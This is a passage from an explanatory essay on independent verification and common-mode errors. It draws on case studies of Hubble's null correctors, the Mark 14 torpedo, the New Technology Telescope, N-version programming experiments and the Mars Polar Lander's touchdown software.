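
For the inverse device, taking the discrepancy again as about 0.4 wave:

n = 0.4 / √(0.01² + 0.14²) ≈ 2.9

If the uncertainties are standard deviations of ordinary random errors, a ratio of 2.9 turns up by chance about once in 230 comparisons. That is a strong reason to investigate, though someone might still call it bad luck. A ratio of 18 practically never happens by chance, so at least one of the two correctors had to contain a gross error.

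The ratio does not show which instrument is wrong. The reflective corrector's better claimed precision doesn't help either, because that figure applied only if the device was assembled correctly, which was the point in question.

If the reflective corrector was wrong, one misplaced lens explains all the readings: the straight fringes from a mirror polished to match it, the curved fringes from the inverse device, and the curved fringes through the refractive corrector. If the reflective corrector was right, both other devices had to be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the other devices has a 5% chance of a gross error and that the reflective corrector, being ten times as trustworthy, has a 0.5% chance. The chance that both other devices are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so the reflective corrector is already twice as likely to be at fault. Two unrelated faults would also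 have to produce about the same amount of aberration, in the directions that a single fault in the reflective corrector would produce. If that coincidence has a one in five chance, the odds against the reflective corrector rise to ten to one.

On these figures, the staff could reasonably have kept trusting the reflective corrector only if they put its chance of a gross error below about 1 in 2,000. They had little basis for doing so, since spherical aberration was a known problem in telescopes of Hubble's type, and members of Perkin-Elmer's own Technical Advisory Group knew it. The calculation somewhat overstates the reliability of the two lesser devices, because the same company built both and might have made related mistakes in them. But a shared mistake would have been another good reason to take them apart and measure them.

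William Jefferys, a Hubble astronomer who attended the reviews after the launch, made the point more simply in Jefferys and Spencer (1992), *Hubble's mirror*, an exchange in an internet discussion group. He could not understand why the engineers had missed that two instruments disagreed with one. Counting instruments works here because the two dissenting ones also agreed on the size of the error. They would have proved much less if they had disagreed with each other too.

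### The case for the staff

The doubts about the inverse device had some basis. Its parts were very sensitive to alignment, and the staff believed that one of its spacings was probably wrong. Witnesses recalled a waiver for such an error, and Rodney mentions a possible problem with the glass of one element, but the investigators could verify neither account. They did find a mistake in the design calculations that gave the device a small amount of spherical aberration. But the people who called the device flawed did not work out how large its error was. An error of at most 0.14 wave can explain about a third of a 0.4-wave reading, which leaves at least 0.26 wave unexplained.

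The refractive corrector also had a small design error, well within its allowance. Its photograph was grainy and speckled, with a washed-out area near the central hole, whereas the reflective corrector gave crisp, high-contrast fringes. An optician would understandably trust the second picture more. The accuracy figures of 0.14 and 0.02 wave come from analyses made in 1990, so nobody had them in 1981. The company could have calculated them from the measured parts if it had taken the question seriously.

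Optical Research Associates, NASA's consultants for the investigation, agreed that the reflective corrector was the logical choice if the company was going to use only one of the two. They also concluded that cross-checking the correctors would have shown "discrepancies too large to ignore". Both conclusions seem right. It was sensible to choose the best instrument for the polishing, but a mistake to disregard the readings from the others.

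NASA's board admitted that its judgments "clearly benefit from hindsight". It knew that there was an error and which photographs to look at, while the opticians in 1981 had many photographs and still had to finish the telescope. Hindsight matters less for the inverse device, because its curved fringes appeared in every test sequence and worried some of the staff at the time.

The dismissed photographs later proved accurate enough for the board to use them in working out the mirror's true shape.

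### Why qualified reviewers did not see the readings

Several people in Perkin-Elmer's Optical Operations Division were deeply concerned about the discrepancies. They went to the head of metrology (the measurement group) and the division manager, who decided to rely on the reflective corrector alone. Some staff remained unconvinced. NASA's board found no sign that anyone formally raised these concerns outside the division, which it described as working in an "artisan, closed-door mode".

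The company employed people who could have interpreted the fringes. Its best optical scientists had worked on the 1.5-metre demonstration mirror and on the design of Hubble's test equipment, but the division that made the mirror did not include them or ask for their help. Rodney reports that the designer of the reflective and inverse correctors never went up the tower to see them in use. NASA's board thought that if he had followed how they were used, the conflicting data probably would not have been discounted.

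The quality staff were not in a position to object. The engineers kept them out of the measurement laboratory, and until 1982 they reported to the project manager, who was also responsible for the schedule. Perkin-Elmer's quality manager said that he had protested several times about the lack of access, but only verbally. He also said that his staff had originally included two qualified optical engineers, and that one resigned because the company wasn't using his skills. A government inspector from the Defense Contract Administration Services came close to finding the problem. On 29 April 1981 he noted in his log that a procedure for tests at the mirror's centre did not require quality staff to help collect or review the data, and he telephoned NASA's representative about it. The refractive corrector's photograph, apparently from the same series of tests, dates from the following month.

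The written procedures did not help inexperienced staff either. Most did not describe a correct result, and none specified how much experience a person needed to approve one. If the instructions for the inverse device had said "straight fringes; stop if they curve by more than this amount", a technician with no optical training could have halted the work. Without that instruction, the decision fell to people who already trusted the reflective corrector.

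The board said the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the project, apparently had a philosophy of settling problems at the lowest possible level and treating any that surfaced at reviews as signs of bad management. John Mangus, a board member, said engineers had been discouraged from taking potential problems to their superiors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Builder to Share Blame in Final Report on Hubble Flaws*. NASA also had fewer people to look for problems. It cut its quality-assurance staff by 70% between 1970 and 1985, according to a statement in the record of a U.S. Senate hearing.

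Budget and schedule pressure made this worse. The Los Angeles Times' *Higher Hubble Bid Offered Mirror Test* (1990) reported that Perkin-Elmer had won the contract with a bid of $64.28 million, against Eastman Kodak's $99.79 million. Kodak's plan included an identical mirror from a second company, so that each firm's test system could check the other's work. Perkin-Elmer's contract eventually reached $451 million. By 1981 the project was far behind schedule and faced cancellation. The guidance sensors had serious technical problems, and managers were worried about contamination of the mirrors, but work on the main mirror seemed to be going well. When polishing ended, the company abandoned the final review of the test data and, to save money, reassigned the last people who might have compared the readings.

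Accounts differ on what NASA knew. The board heard testimony that NASA managers were unaware of the conflicting data. Physics Today, in an article on the legal settlement over the mirror, quoted C. Michael Armstrong, head of Hughes, as saying that NASA knew everything Perkin-Elmer knew about the polishing. Hughes had bought the Danbury plant and had an interest in having NASA share the blame. But Rodney also found testimony that optical experts at Marshall had reviewed and approved fringe photographs during the work. NASA probably saw some of the data but not the conflict, since photographs taken through the reflective corrector alone would have looked excellent.

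### The tests that nobody ran

On 21 May 1981, the same month as the refractive corrector's photograph, an internal audit team led by Perkin-Elmer's assistant program director recommended another test of the mirror's shape. The team wanted to uncover "some gross error such as an incorrect null corrector". It proposed either studying the pattern of a reflected laser beam or running a Hartmann test, in which an optician covers the mirror with a plate full of holes and records where the narrow beams of light land.

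Such a test needed care, but it was far easier than measuring to a hundredth of a wavelength. The error in the light wave grew as r⁴ and reached 4.2 micrometres at the rim, so it changed the direction of a ray there by 4 × 4.2 micrometres / 1.2 metres, or 14 millionths of a radian. Over the 11 metres to the mirror's centre of curvature, the ray would move by about 0.15 millimetres. The mirror's intended shape already displaces the same ray by about 14 millimetres, so the optician would have had to predict and measure the pattern to better than 1%.

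The team also recommended a simple check of the assembled telescope with a flat mirror about 12 inches (30 centimetres) across, again to look for gross errors. The later focus test used an aperture of about this size, but the staff ran it for another purpose. Rodney found no document showing how the company had dealt with the recommendations. NASA's board mentions an advisory group, perhaps the same team, that suggested simple tests late in the project. The board found that managers did not seriously consider them, mainly because nobody thought a gross error was a realistic risk, and partly because of cost and schedule. Scientists who had worked on the telescope gave much the same explanation in July 1990, in a Hartford Courant story that the Roanoke Times (1990) carried. They said the step was so basic that everyone assumed it would be done right.

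A full test of the finished telescope would have been a much bigger undertaking. Starlight reaches a telescope as a parallel beam that fills the whole main mirror. To imitate this on the ground, engineers would have had to send light out through the telescope and reflect it back with a flat mirror 2.4 metres wide. They would also have had to check the flat mirror, possibly with a spherical mirror about 15% larger. The board estimated that the test would have cost about as much as the optical assembly.

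Perkin-Elmer and NASA thought that only a test at full accuracy was worthwhile, since each mirror had already exceeded its own specification. The staff dismissed the two correctors for the same reason. This reasoning holds if the only remaining worry is a small loss of quality, but a crude test is enough to detect a gross error. Cheaper facilities may also have existed. Reason's *The Trouble with Hubble* cites a report in Aviation Week that the Air Force had offered NASA its spy-satellite facilities to test the mirrors, although this is second-hand.

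Jefferys thought that a Hartmann test could have detected the problem fairly cheaply, and added that even a plastic ruler would have shown that the lens was out of place. Henry Spencer, the other main participant in the exchange, replied that two tests had already detected the error, so detection had never been the difficulty. He thought only blurred images from the complete telescope would have been impossible to argue away. Jefferys accepted much of this, and said that staff at a fairly low level could dismiss the anomalies because the tests lacked "visibility", meaning oversight by people outside the testing.

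Spencer is probably right that the opticians would have found a reason to reject one more crude reading if no one else had seen it. But the audit team had proposed its tests specifically to look for a faulty null corrector. A bad result would have gone back to that team, which would have been much less willing to blame unreliable equipment.

### Handling a discrepancy

The Hubble readings suggest a procedure for anyone who has two instruments that disagree.

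1. **Compare the discrepancy with the error of each instrument.** Before the test, the staff should write down the expected result and the largest departure that ordinary error could cause. If nobody knows an instrument's error, somebody has to estimate it before calling the instrument unreliable. For the refractive corrector, this step would have shown that the discrepancy was 20 times the device's own error.

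2. **Name a cause and calculate its effect.** "The inverse corrector has a spacing error" is only a start. The staff should have asked which spacing was wrong, by how much, and whether that would produce the curves in the photograph. A real defect that accounts for a third of the reading leaves the case open.

3. **Test that cause.** If the inverse device was to blame, measuring its spacings should have revealed the fault. The explanation also made a prediction that cost nothing to check: the refractive corrector, which had no parts in common with the inverse device, should have shown a good mirror. The photograph of May 1981 contradicted this. Anyone testing the explanation should also measure the trusted instrument. The 1990 board first met on 5 July and heard by mid-August that a misplaced lens was the probable cause, so the search took about six weeks.

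4. **Have an outsider approve the explanation.** This person must understand the instrument, must not answer to whoever is responsible for the schedule, and must be able to stop the work. At Perkin-Elmer, the opticians understood the fringes but had built the device in question, while most of the quality staff could not interpret them. One of the designers could have signed off on the optics if he had reported on this matter to somebody outside the project.

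## Choosing a second check that does not share the first one's error

A second instrument can expose a mistake in the first only if the mistake affects the two differently. If it shifts both readings by the same amount, the instruments agree, and whoever compares them becomes more confident without good reason. This is a common-mode error, which affects two supposedly separate things at once, such as a system and its test, or two tests of the same system.

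### How a shared error cancels out

Many tests report the difference between the system and a reference inside the instrument. If the system is off by s and the reference by t, the reading is s − t. Suppose that one mistake contributes an amount c to both, while unrelated causes add a to the system's error and b to the reference's:

reading = (c + a) − (c + b) = a − b

The shared part of the error, c, cancels out, however large it is. For example, a tailor whose tape measure has stretched will cut trousers too long, then measure them with the same tape and find the length correct.

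For checks that only pass or reject, the equivalent definition uses probabilities. Two checks are independent for a given fault if

P(both miss it) = P(first misses it) × P(second misses it)

A shared cause makes the left side larger than the right. Two checks that rely on the same stretched tape are not independent, even if different operators do them on different dates or in different buildings.

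A check can share an error with the system it tests or with another check. The people who build a test may adopt an assumption that the system's designers also made. A factory may use the same instrument to make an object and to verify it. Two tests may also rely on the same reference, like two clocks that agree because both were set from one slow watch.

Perkin-Elmer used the same instrument, the reflective null corrector, to shape Hubble's mirror and to verify it, polishing until the instrument showed almost no error. The refractive and inverse null correctors did not share the reflective corrector's error, so the company had two independent checks without having planned any, but staff discounted their readings. NASA's board thought that complete reliance on one device should have alerted the agency's managers to the possibility of a gross error, and noted that other telescope programmes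 had already made such errors.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The design and the testing of the US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo apparently relied on the same assumption, that the water pressure at the torpedo's surface indicates its depth. Before firing, a submarine's crew set the running depth, and a mechanism steered the torpedo up or down until the pressure matched. The Navy tested the torpedoes by firing them on a range in Narragansett Bay. The Destroyer History Foundation says each carried an exercise head with the same shape and size as the warhead, filled with water that was expelled at the end of the run so the torpedo would float. A recorder inside the head logged the depth.

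Pressure is a good measure of depth for an object at rest, but water speeds up as it flows around a moving torpedo, which lowers the pressure on most of the hull. Levy measured this effect on the Mark 13, a torpedo dropped from aircraft, in *Pressure Distribution Measurements on the MK 13-1, 13-2, and 13-2A Torpedoes*, a report for the wartime National Defense Research Committee. Levy found that the pressure was too low along about 82% of the body. The intake of the depth control was in this region, so the mechanism steered the torpedo below its set depth. The recorder in the exercise head was also exposed to low pressure, so it showed too shallow a depth.

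Suppose a torpedo is set to run at depth d, but the pressure at its depth control and at its recorder is too low, so the control reads too shallow by e and the recorder by r. The torpedo then runs at d + e, and the recorder shows d + e − r. If e and r are equal, the recorder shows exactly d. Levy pointed out that the recorder could show the set depth while the torpedo ran too deep.

At 40 knots, the dynamic pressure of the water, ½ρv², equals the pressure of a column of water about 71 feet high. If the flow lowers the pressure at the intake by just 14% of that, the torpedo runs ten feet too deep.

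The Navy's other pre-war test had a different flaw. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, the testers replaced the magnetic sensor, which was meant to set off the warhead beneath a ship, with an upward-looking camera. They counted a run as a success if the torpedo passed under the target, so a torpedo running ten feet too deep would also have counted.

Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* recounts that the submarine Sargo fired 13 torpedoes in December 1941 and hit nothing. Bad aim or a faulty exploder could have caused such misses, so they did not prove that the torpedoes were running at the wrong depth. The Naval Submarine League notes that the exploder's magnetic part did fail, which hid the deep running and prolonged the search for the causes.

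Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who took command of the submarines in the Southwest Pacific in May 1942, had a fishing net strung across Frenchman's Bay at Albany, Western Australia. On 20 June his men began firing at it from 850 yards with unarmed torpedoes prepared to weigh as much as live ones. The first two, set to run at 10 feet, cut the net at 25 and 18 feet. The average error was 11 feet, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia.

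Lockwood had tested the torpedoes without asking for specific approval from the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for them. The Bureau rejected his results and blamed the torpedoes' trim (their balance in the water), according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. On 18 July the submarine Saury fired five more torpedoes at the net, and all of them ran deep. The Bureau ran its own tests on 1 August and found an error of 10 feet.

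The net was crude, but it measured depth as the distance from the surface to the hole a torpedo made. The net could sag or drift, and a torpedo might not have settled at its final depth after 850 yards. None of these errors were related to the pressure along the hull, and none was likely to produce an 11-foot discrepancy.

The evidence that the Mark 14's recorder shared its depth control's error is indirect, since Levy measured a different torpedo, but the Mark 14's recorder also sat in the exercise head, which makes a similar error likely. Weight may also have contributed. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series, blames the deep running on the light dummy warheads the Navy used in testing. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, reports that in spring 1942 the Bureau admitted to an error of four feet and attributed it to test heads lighter than warheads. Even if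 that was right, it left six or seven feet unexplained. Lockwood's test could detect both problems because his torpedoes had the correct weight and the net did not depend on pressure.

### The New Technology Telescope

On the night of 22 March 1989, 13 months before Hubble's launch, the European Southern Observatory (ESO) took the first astronomical images with its 3.58-metre New Technology Telescope in Chile. *"First Light" in the NTT* (Wilson, 1989) reports that engineers preparing for that night had found spherical aberration about five times the largest amount they expected. The fixed part was about 0.5 arcseconds, which exceeded the specification.

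ESO had accepted the telescope's optics on 11 May 1988, based on measurements with the main mirror on its manufacturing support, according to ESO (1988). A test on 30 June with the mirror in its final mounting gave excellent agreement, as did a test of the adjustable supports on 8 July. Wilson did not yet know the cause of the aberration when he wrote. doc.surf's *New Technology Telescope*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, attributes it to a miscalibrated null corrector.

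All three tests probably used the same flawed null corrector as their reference, since none of them revealed the aberration. The engineers changed the mirror's support from one test to the next, so they learned about the supports but nothing new about the corrector. They found the error when they analysed the image of a real star, which required no null corrector.

ESO could repair the fault without repolishing because the telescope had active optics, a system of adjustable supports that bend the mirror slightly to remove errors in its shape. The engineers used it to reduce the aberration to within a tenth of an arcsecond, although this used much more of the system's range than they had expected. The images were the sharpest anyone had recorded from the ground.

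Other mirrors may have had similar faults. In *Mirror Aberration Communication*, a 1990 letter in Physics Today, a University of Hawaii researcher wrote that his group had used defocused star images to test main mirrors and had found spherical aberration in every one. He concluded that testing methods lacked accuracy and that an error like Hubble's was "highly likely to happen". That goes rather far, since small errors in several mirrors do not make an error ten times the tolerance likely. But the group's results do suggest that manufacturers should not have assumed their correctors were right.

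### How much a shared cause matters

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model to estimate the effect of shared causes. Suppose that each of two checks misses a certain fault with probability p, and that a fraction β of these misses comes from a cause that makes both checks fail together. The remaining misses occur independently. Then

P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each check misses the fault 1% of the time and the misses are all independent, both miss it 0.01% of the time. If 10% of the misses have a shared cause, the result is

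0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.11%

The chance that both checks miss the fault is about eleven times what it would be if they were independent, and the shared cause accounts for more than nine tenths of that chance. A third check of the same kind would lower it only from 0.108% to 0.100%, because in this model the shared cause makes every check fail at once. If the team instead used a second check for which β was 1%, the two would miss the fault about 0.02% of the time.

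The shared-cause term becomes the larger of the two once β exceeds roughly p, so the better the individual checks are, the more the result depends on what they have in common. If each check misses 1% of faults, the shared-cause term is larger once more than about 1% of the misses have a shared cause. If each misses one fault in 10,000, that threshold falls to about one miss in 10,000.

β is hard to estimate. People usually base it on experience with similar equipment, and there is little of that for a one-off device such as Perkin-Elmer's reflective null corrector. The model still shows how quickly an optimistic assumption about independence breaks down.

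### Do separately written programs fail independently?

In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, and the computer accepts the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority should almost never be wrong. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether the versions do fail independently.

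Advanced students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to analyse simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, a task that came from an aerospace company. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random test cases, which differed between programs so that the acceptance test would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million cases.

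The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the 127 or so that their individual failure rates would imply if the failures had been independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed together.

According to the published counts, an average program failed on 0.07% of cases, and at least two programs in an average group of three failed together on about 0.004%. Voting among three programs would therefore have made failures about 19 times rarer, compared with more than 600 times rarer if the programs had failed independently. In an average pair, fewer than 2% of one program's failures coincided with a failure of the other, but because the programs were so reliable, that small overlap was enough to cancel most of the benefit expected from independence.

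About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in the limited precision of the task. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be 0° but forgot that it could also be 180°. These mistakes came from parts of the problem that many people find difficult, not from copying, and the common failures involved programs from both universities.

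Eckhardt and Lee had published a mathematical account of this in 1985. Let θ be the share of all possible programs that would fail on a given case. Two separately written programs both fail on it with probability θ², and averaging over all cases gives

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the prediction under independence. The variance is zero only if all cases are equally hard. Suppose, with invented figures, that one case in a hundred makes 7% of programs fail and the rest make none fail. The average failure rate is 0.07%, as in the experiment, but two programs fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts. This can happen even if the programmers work in complete isolation.

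Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment used a casual programming process, too little testing and a small problem with limited room for different solutions. In a UCLA experiment with six programs, the programmers had removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written around 1990, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same case, and the vote then fails just as it would if the faults were identical. They added that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page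 specification prescribed so much of the design that it left less room for different solutions than their own six-page specification.

Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but the strongest support for it came from a follow-up study led by David Eckhardt of NASA's Langley Research Center, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The study used 20 programs from four universities and also found that they did not fail independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in it. Voting still reduced failures, with groups of three failing on 0.02% of cases, against 0.6% for single programs.

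The critics were right that student programs of a few hundred lines differ from aircraft software. Knight and Leveson acknowledged this and claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem. Better methods may reduce the overlap, but relying on that reduction would require measuring it, which is practically impossible at the highest levels of reliability. American regulators expect critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and testing two versions for that long on a single machine would take more than 100,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in this range, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

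Cost used to limit N-version programming, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to experiment with many versions again. But lower cost does not necessarily make the versions more independent, and AI models on a panel that grades answers may not be independent either.

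### What independence took in optics

NASA considered Hubble's main mirror so difficult to make that it had Perkin-Elmer hire Eastman Kodak to make a second one. Kodak made and tested its mirror using entirely different methods. It checked the mirror during polishing with both a refractive and a reflective null corrector, and the reflective one had a completely different design from Perkin-Elmer's. The finished mirror matched the templates set by both correctors to better than 0.014 wave rms.

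Like Perkin-Elmer, Kodak used its correctors to guide the polishing as well as to verify the result. But Kodak had two correctors, and one mirror cannot match both if they require different shapes. If the mirror matches each to within 0.014 wave, the correctors match each other to within 0.028 wave. An error of 0.4 wave could have escaped notice only if both correctors had almost the same error, despite containing different parts. NASA's board had "every reason to believe" that Kodak's mirror had the correct shape.

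NASA chose Perkin-Elmer's mirror over Kodak's for the flight, though both had excellent test results. Comparing the two reports could not have revealed the problem, because each manufacturer had measured its mirror against its own template. Someone would have had to measure Perkin-Elmer's mirror with Kodak's equipment. Kodak's original bid had included having two manufacturers test each other's mirrors, but NASA bought the second mirror without this exchange.

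Perkin-Elmer used two independent tests on Hubble's secondary mirror, which is 0.3 metres wide. One was a Hindle test, which relies on the fact that light from one focus of a hyperboloid reflects as if it had come from the other. A spherical surface centred on that other focus sends the light straight back, and the optician sees straight fringes if the mirror is correct. The test needs no template of the mirror's aspheric shape, only a good sphere, which opticians can verify easily. The secondary mirror met its specification. Perkin-Elmer therefore knew how to check an aspheric surface in two ways, and it did so on the secondary mirror, where a second test was presumably cheaper.

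For large mirrors, opticians later adopted the computer-generated holograms that Burge developed to test null correctors. Such a hologram, a pattern of fine lines on glass, does the same job as Perkin-Elmer's inverse null corrector but has no internal spacing to get wrong. With a hologram, Perkin-Elmer's staff would have had to blame the curved fringes on the pattern, which a machine draws and an inspector can measure separately.

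An independent check may still share an input with the first one. A null corrector and a hologram both depend on the specified mirror shape. If somebody enters the wrong conic constant in the calculations for both, the two will agree on the wrong shape. The table below compares several checks with a reflective null corrector.

| Second check | Where its own errors come from | What it shares with the reflective corrector |
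|---|---|---|
| Refractive null corrector | Lens spacings, uneven glass | The specified shape |
| Computer-generated hologram | Position of the lines, quality of the glass | The specified shape |
| Hartmann test | Position of the holes, calculation of the expected pattern | The specified shape |
| Star images from the telescope | Camera optics, alignment, the other mirror | Nothing in the apparatus |

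Starlight is the most independent of these references, but it can be used only at the end, when repairs cost the most. It still helped with Hubble's repair. Burrows argues that engineers could design the corrective optics with confidence because the images from orbit agreed with measurements of the faulty apparatus on the ground, two sources with no plausible error in common.

### When a crude check is the better buy

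A second check at full accuracy can be expensive, whether it requires a complete second mirror like Kodak's or a full test of the finished telescope. A check for gross errors is much cheaper, and the beta-factor model can roughly compare the two checks.

Suppose that the main test misses a gross error with probability p. The project can add a similar precise test, which shares a fraction β of the main test's misses, or a crude test that misses a fraction m of gross errors for completely unrelated reasons. With the crude test, the chance that both miss the error is pm. With the precise one, it is βp + ((1 − β)p)². The crude test is better if

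m < β + (1 − β)²p

For small p this is approximately m < β. If 10% of the precise tests' misses have a shared cause, a crude test that misses one gross error in ten is about as useful as a second precise test. If half of the misses have a shared cause, the crude test can miss nearly half of all gross errors and still be as useful as the second precise test.

A crude test of Hubble's mirror that could detect only errors of 0.1 wave rms or more would have missed errors between that size and the tolerance of about 0.04 wave. By a standard approximation, an rms error of σ waves multiplies the peak brightness of a star's image by exp(−(2πσ)²), so an error of 0.1 wave would have reduced it by about a third at the test wavelength. That would have disappointed astronomers, but the mirror's actual error caused a far larger loss. To rule out these smaller errors as well, NASA would have needed a second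 test as accurate as the first.

A project that can run only one extra check should therefore first list what could make the main test wrong, including its reference, its parts, the physical effect it relies on and the specification behind it. The best addition is often the cheapest test that avoids most of those sources of error. A fishing net was enough for the Mark 14, and if the Navy had hung one in Narragansett Bay before the war, its engineers would probably have found the fault without losing a target.

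## Testing the Mars Polar Lander's touchdown software and testing again after a repair

On 4 June 1998, seven months before launch, engineers deployed the legs of Mars Polar Lander on the ground with its touchdown software running. The test could have revealed the fault that probably destroyed the lander, but the touchdown sensors were miswired and no signal got through. After correcting the wiring, the engineers repeated the step in which technicians pushed on the lander's feet, but not the leg deployment, which could trigger the fault.

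### How the lander was supposed to detect the ground

According to JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the lander was to unfold its three legs at a height of about 1,500 metres while still hanging from its parachute, then drop away and slow down with 12 small rocket engines. Its radar used a single antenna for several jobs, to save money and weight, and could not measure heights below about 40 metres. At that height the software was to start responding to touchdown sensors in the legs.

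Each leg had a Hall-effect sensor, which responds to magnetic fields, mounted next to a magnet. When the foot touched the ground, it would shift the sensor and magnet relative to each other, which would weaken the field at the sensor and switch the sensor on. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of contact, because their thrust could otherwise tip the lander over. The software therefore stopped all the engines as soon as the sensor on any one leg switched on. This protected the lander if a sensor was dead or the lander came down at an angle, but it also meant that one false signal was enough to stop the engines.

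The software read each sensor 100 times a second and registered a touchdown only if a sensor was on in two successive readings. The sensor circuit had no electrical filter, so the two-reading rule had to screen out brief disturbances.

### How a brief signal could stop the engines a minute later

The legs sprang open with a jolt, which usually switched the sensors on for a moment. In ground tests, the average length of this false signal ranged from 5 to 33 milliseconds. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds can't cover two readings, and a signal of 20 milliseconds or more always does. In between, the outcome depends on when the signal starts. If the timing is random, a signal of d milliseconds covers two readings with probability

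P = (d − 10)/10

A 12-millisecond signal therefore has a 20% chance of registering as a touchdown, and a 16-millisecond signal has a 60% chance.

From several minutes before the lander entered the atmosphere, the software went through the same steps for each leg every 10 milliseconds:

1. Read the sensor and keep the previous reading.
2. If the sensor is on in both readings, set that leg's touchdown flag.
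3. If the flag is set, the sensor counts as healthy and engine cut-off is enabled, stop the engines.

The second step could set the flag, but no step cleared it. When the radar reported 40 metres, the software checked the sensors once, marked any that were on as failed, and ignored those from then on. It then enabled engine cut-off. The table shows the sequence for one leg whose false signal lasted long enough to register.

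| Moment | Sensor | Touchdown flag | Sensor's health | Engine cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs open | Off | Not set | Good | Disabled |
| Legs spring open at about 1,500 metres | On for two readings | Set | Good | Disabled |
| The following minute | Off | Still set | Good | Disabled |
| Radar reports 40 metres | Off, so it passes the check | Still set | Good | Enabled, and the engines stop |

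The check at 40 metres protected the lander from a broken sensor but not from a working one that had given a single false signal. If a sensor had stuck on, the software would have ignored it, and the lander could have landed safely using the signals from the other two legs. But a sensor that had switched on briefly and then recovered would pass the check, and the flag from its false signal would remain set.

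The Mars Polar Lander's software lacked one line of code that programmers added for the lander planned for 2001. The line resets the flag to "false" in every cycle before the software compares the two readings. It would have cleared the flag within about 10 milliseconds of the end of the false signal, roughly a minute before the flag could do any harm.

At 40 metres the lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second. Gravity on Mars accelerates a falling object by about 3.7 metres per second every second, so without its engines the lander would have hit the ground at

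v = √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) = √465 ≈ 21.6 metres per second

JPL rounds the impact speed to 22 metres per second in one passage and gives about 20 in another. The fall would have lasted 2.3 seconds. The planned touchdown speed was 2.4 metres per second, so the lander would have hit the ground at nine times that speed, with about 80 times the energy its legs were supposed to absorb.

### What the requirement and the unit tests left out

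The lander's system requirements had the software start reading the sensors before entry to keep the processor's workload constant, because sudden changes in workload had caused trouble on other missions. The same paragraph barred the software from using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure the project later changed to 40. Under other requirements, the software had to check each sensor before use and follow the two-reading rule.

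Engineers then turned these requirements into a more detailed software specification. They carried over everything except the sentence about not using the data too early. That sentence protected the lander against false signals but didn't mention them, so anyone who left it out had no way to see that the omission put the lander at risk.

The requirement not to use the sensor data before the lander reached 40 metres might not have been enough even if it had been kept. Because the code did nothing with the engines before that point, a programmer could have argued that it did not "use" the data. JPL thought that a test of this requirement could have caught the fault. It was more confident that a unit test would have found the error if the specification had called for protection against signals from leg deployment.

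Unit tests check one piece of software at a time against its specification. Here the programmers and the testers worked from the same incomplete document, so the omission affected both the code and the tests. This was a common-mode error, like the misplaced lens used in both shaping and certifying Hubble's mirror. More unit tests based on the same specification would probably have passed too.

One unit test simulated a similar fault, a sensor that was permanently on. The software marked the sensor as bad, ignored it and stopped the engines when the other sensors detected the real landing. JPL found that this result gave the engineers some confidence in the software. The software had handled that fault correctly, but nobody simulated a sensor that switched on and then off again.

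People on the project had already seen such a signal on 16 June 1997, when a test of the leg mechanism recorded the sensors' brief response to the jolt. On 30 June, reviewers went through the touchdown code line by line without considering the signal. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about it, was not at the review. JPL could not establish exactly why the information did not reach the programmers. It suggested that the mechanical engineers may not have passed on their results in time, or that a systems engineer who heard about the signal may have assumed that the 40-metre rule already dealt with it.

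The working conditions made such a lapse more likely. JPL found that much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. Many important technical areas depended on a single person, with no colleague to question their work. The board concluded that communication between groups had broken down as a result.

### The test with the miswired sensors

The system test of June 1998 used the real legs and the touchdown software together. When the legs sprang open, the sensors probably produced their usual false signals, but the wiring error hid them. Technicians then pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, and the software did not detect that either.

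The push on the footpads served as a positive control. Its failure showed that the test could not have detected any touchdown signal, including a false one at leg deployment. The engineers later traced the problem to an error in a wiring drawing and rewired the legs. With the original wiring, the lander would presumably have kept its engines running after it reached the ground.

The technicians pushed on the footpads again, and this time the sensors signaled a touchdown. Nobody repeated the leg deployment. The second push showed that the sensors could now send a signal to the software, but not what signals they would send when the legs sprang open. The only system test of that had taken place while the sensors were effectively disconnected.

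The tests before launch covered every ingredient of the failure, but never all of them together:

| Test | Legs sprang open | Sensors' signals could get through | Touchdown software running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg mechanism, June 1997 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unit tests | No | Simulated signals only | Yes |
| System test, 4 June 1998 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repeat after the rewiring | No | Yes | Yes |

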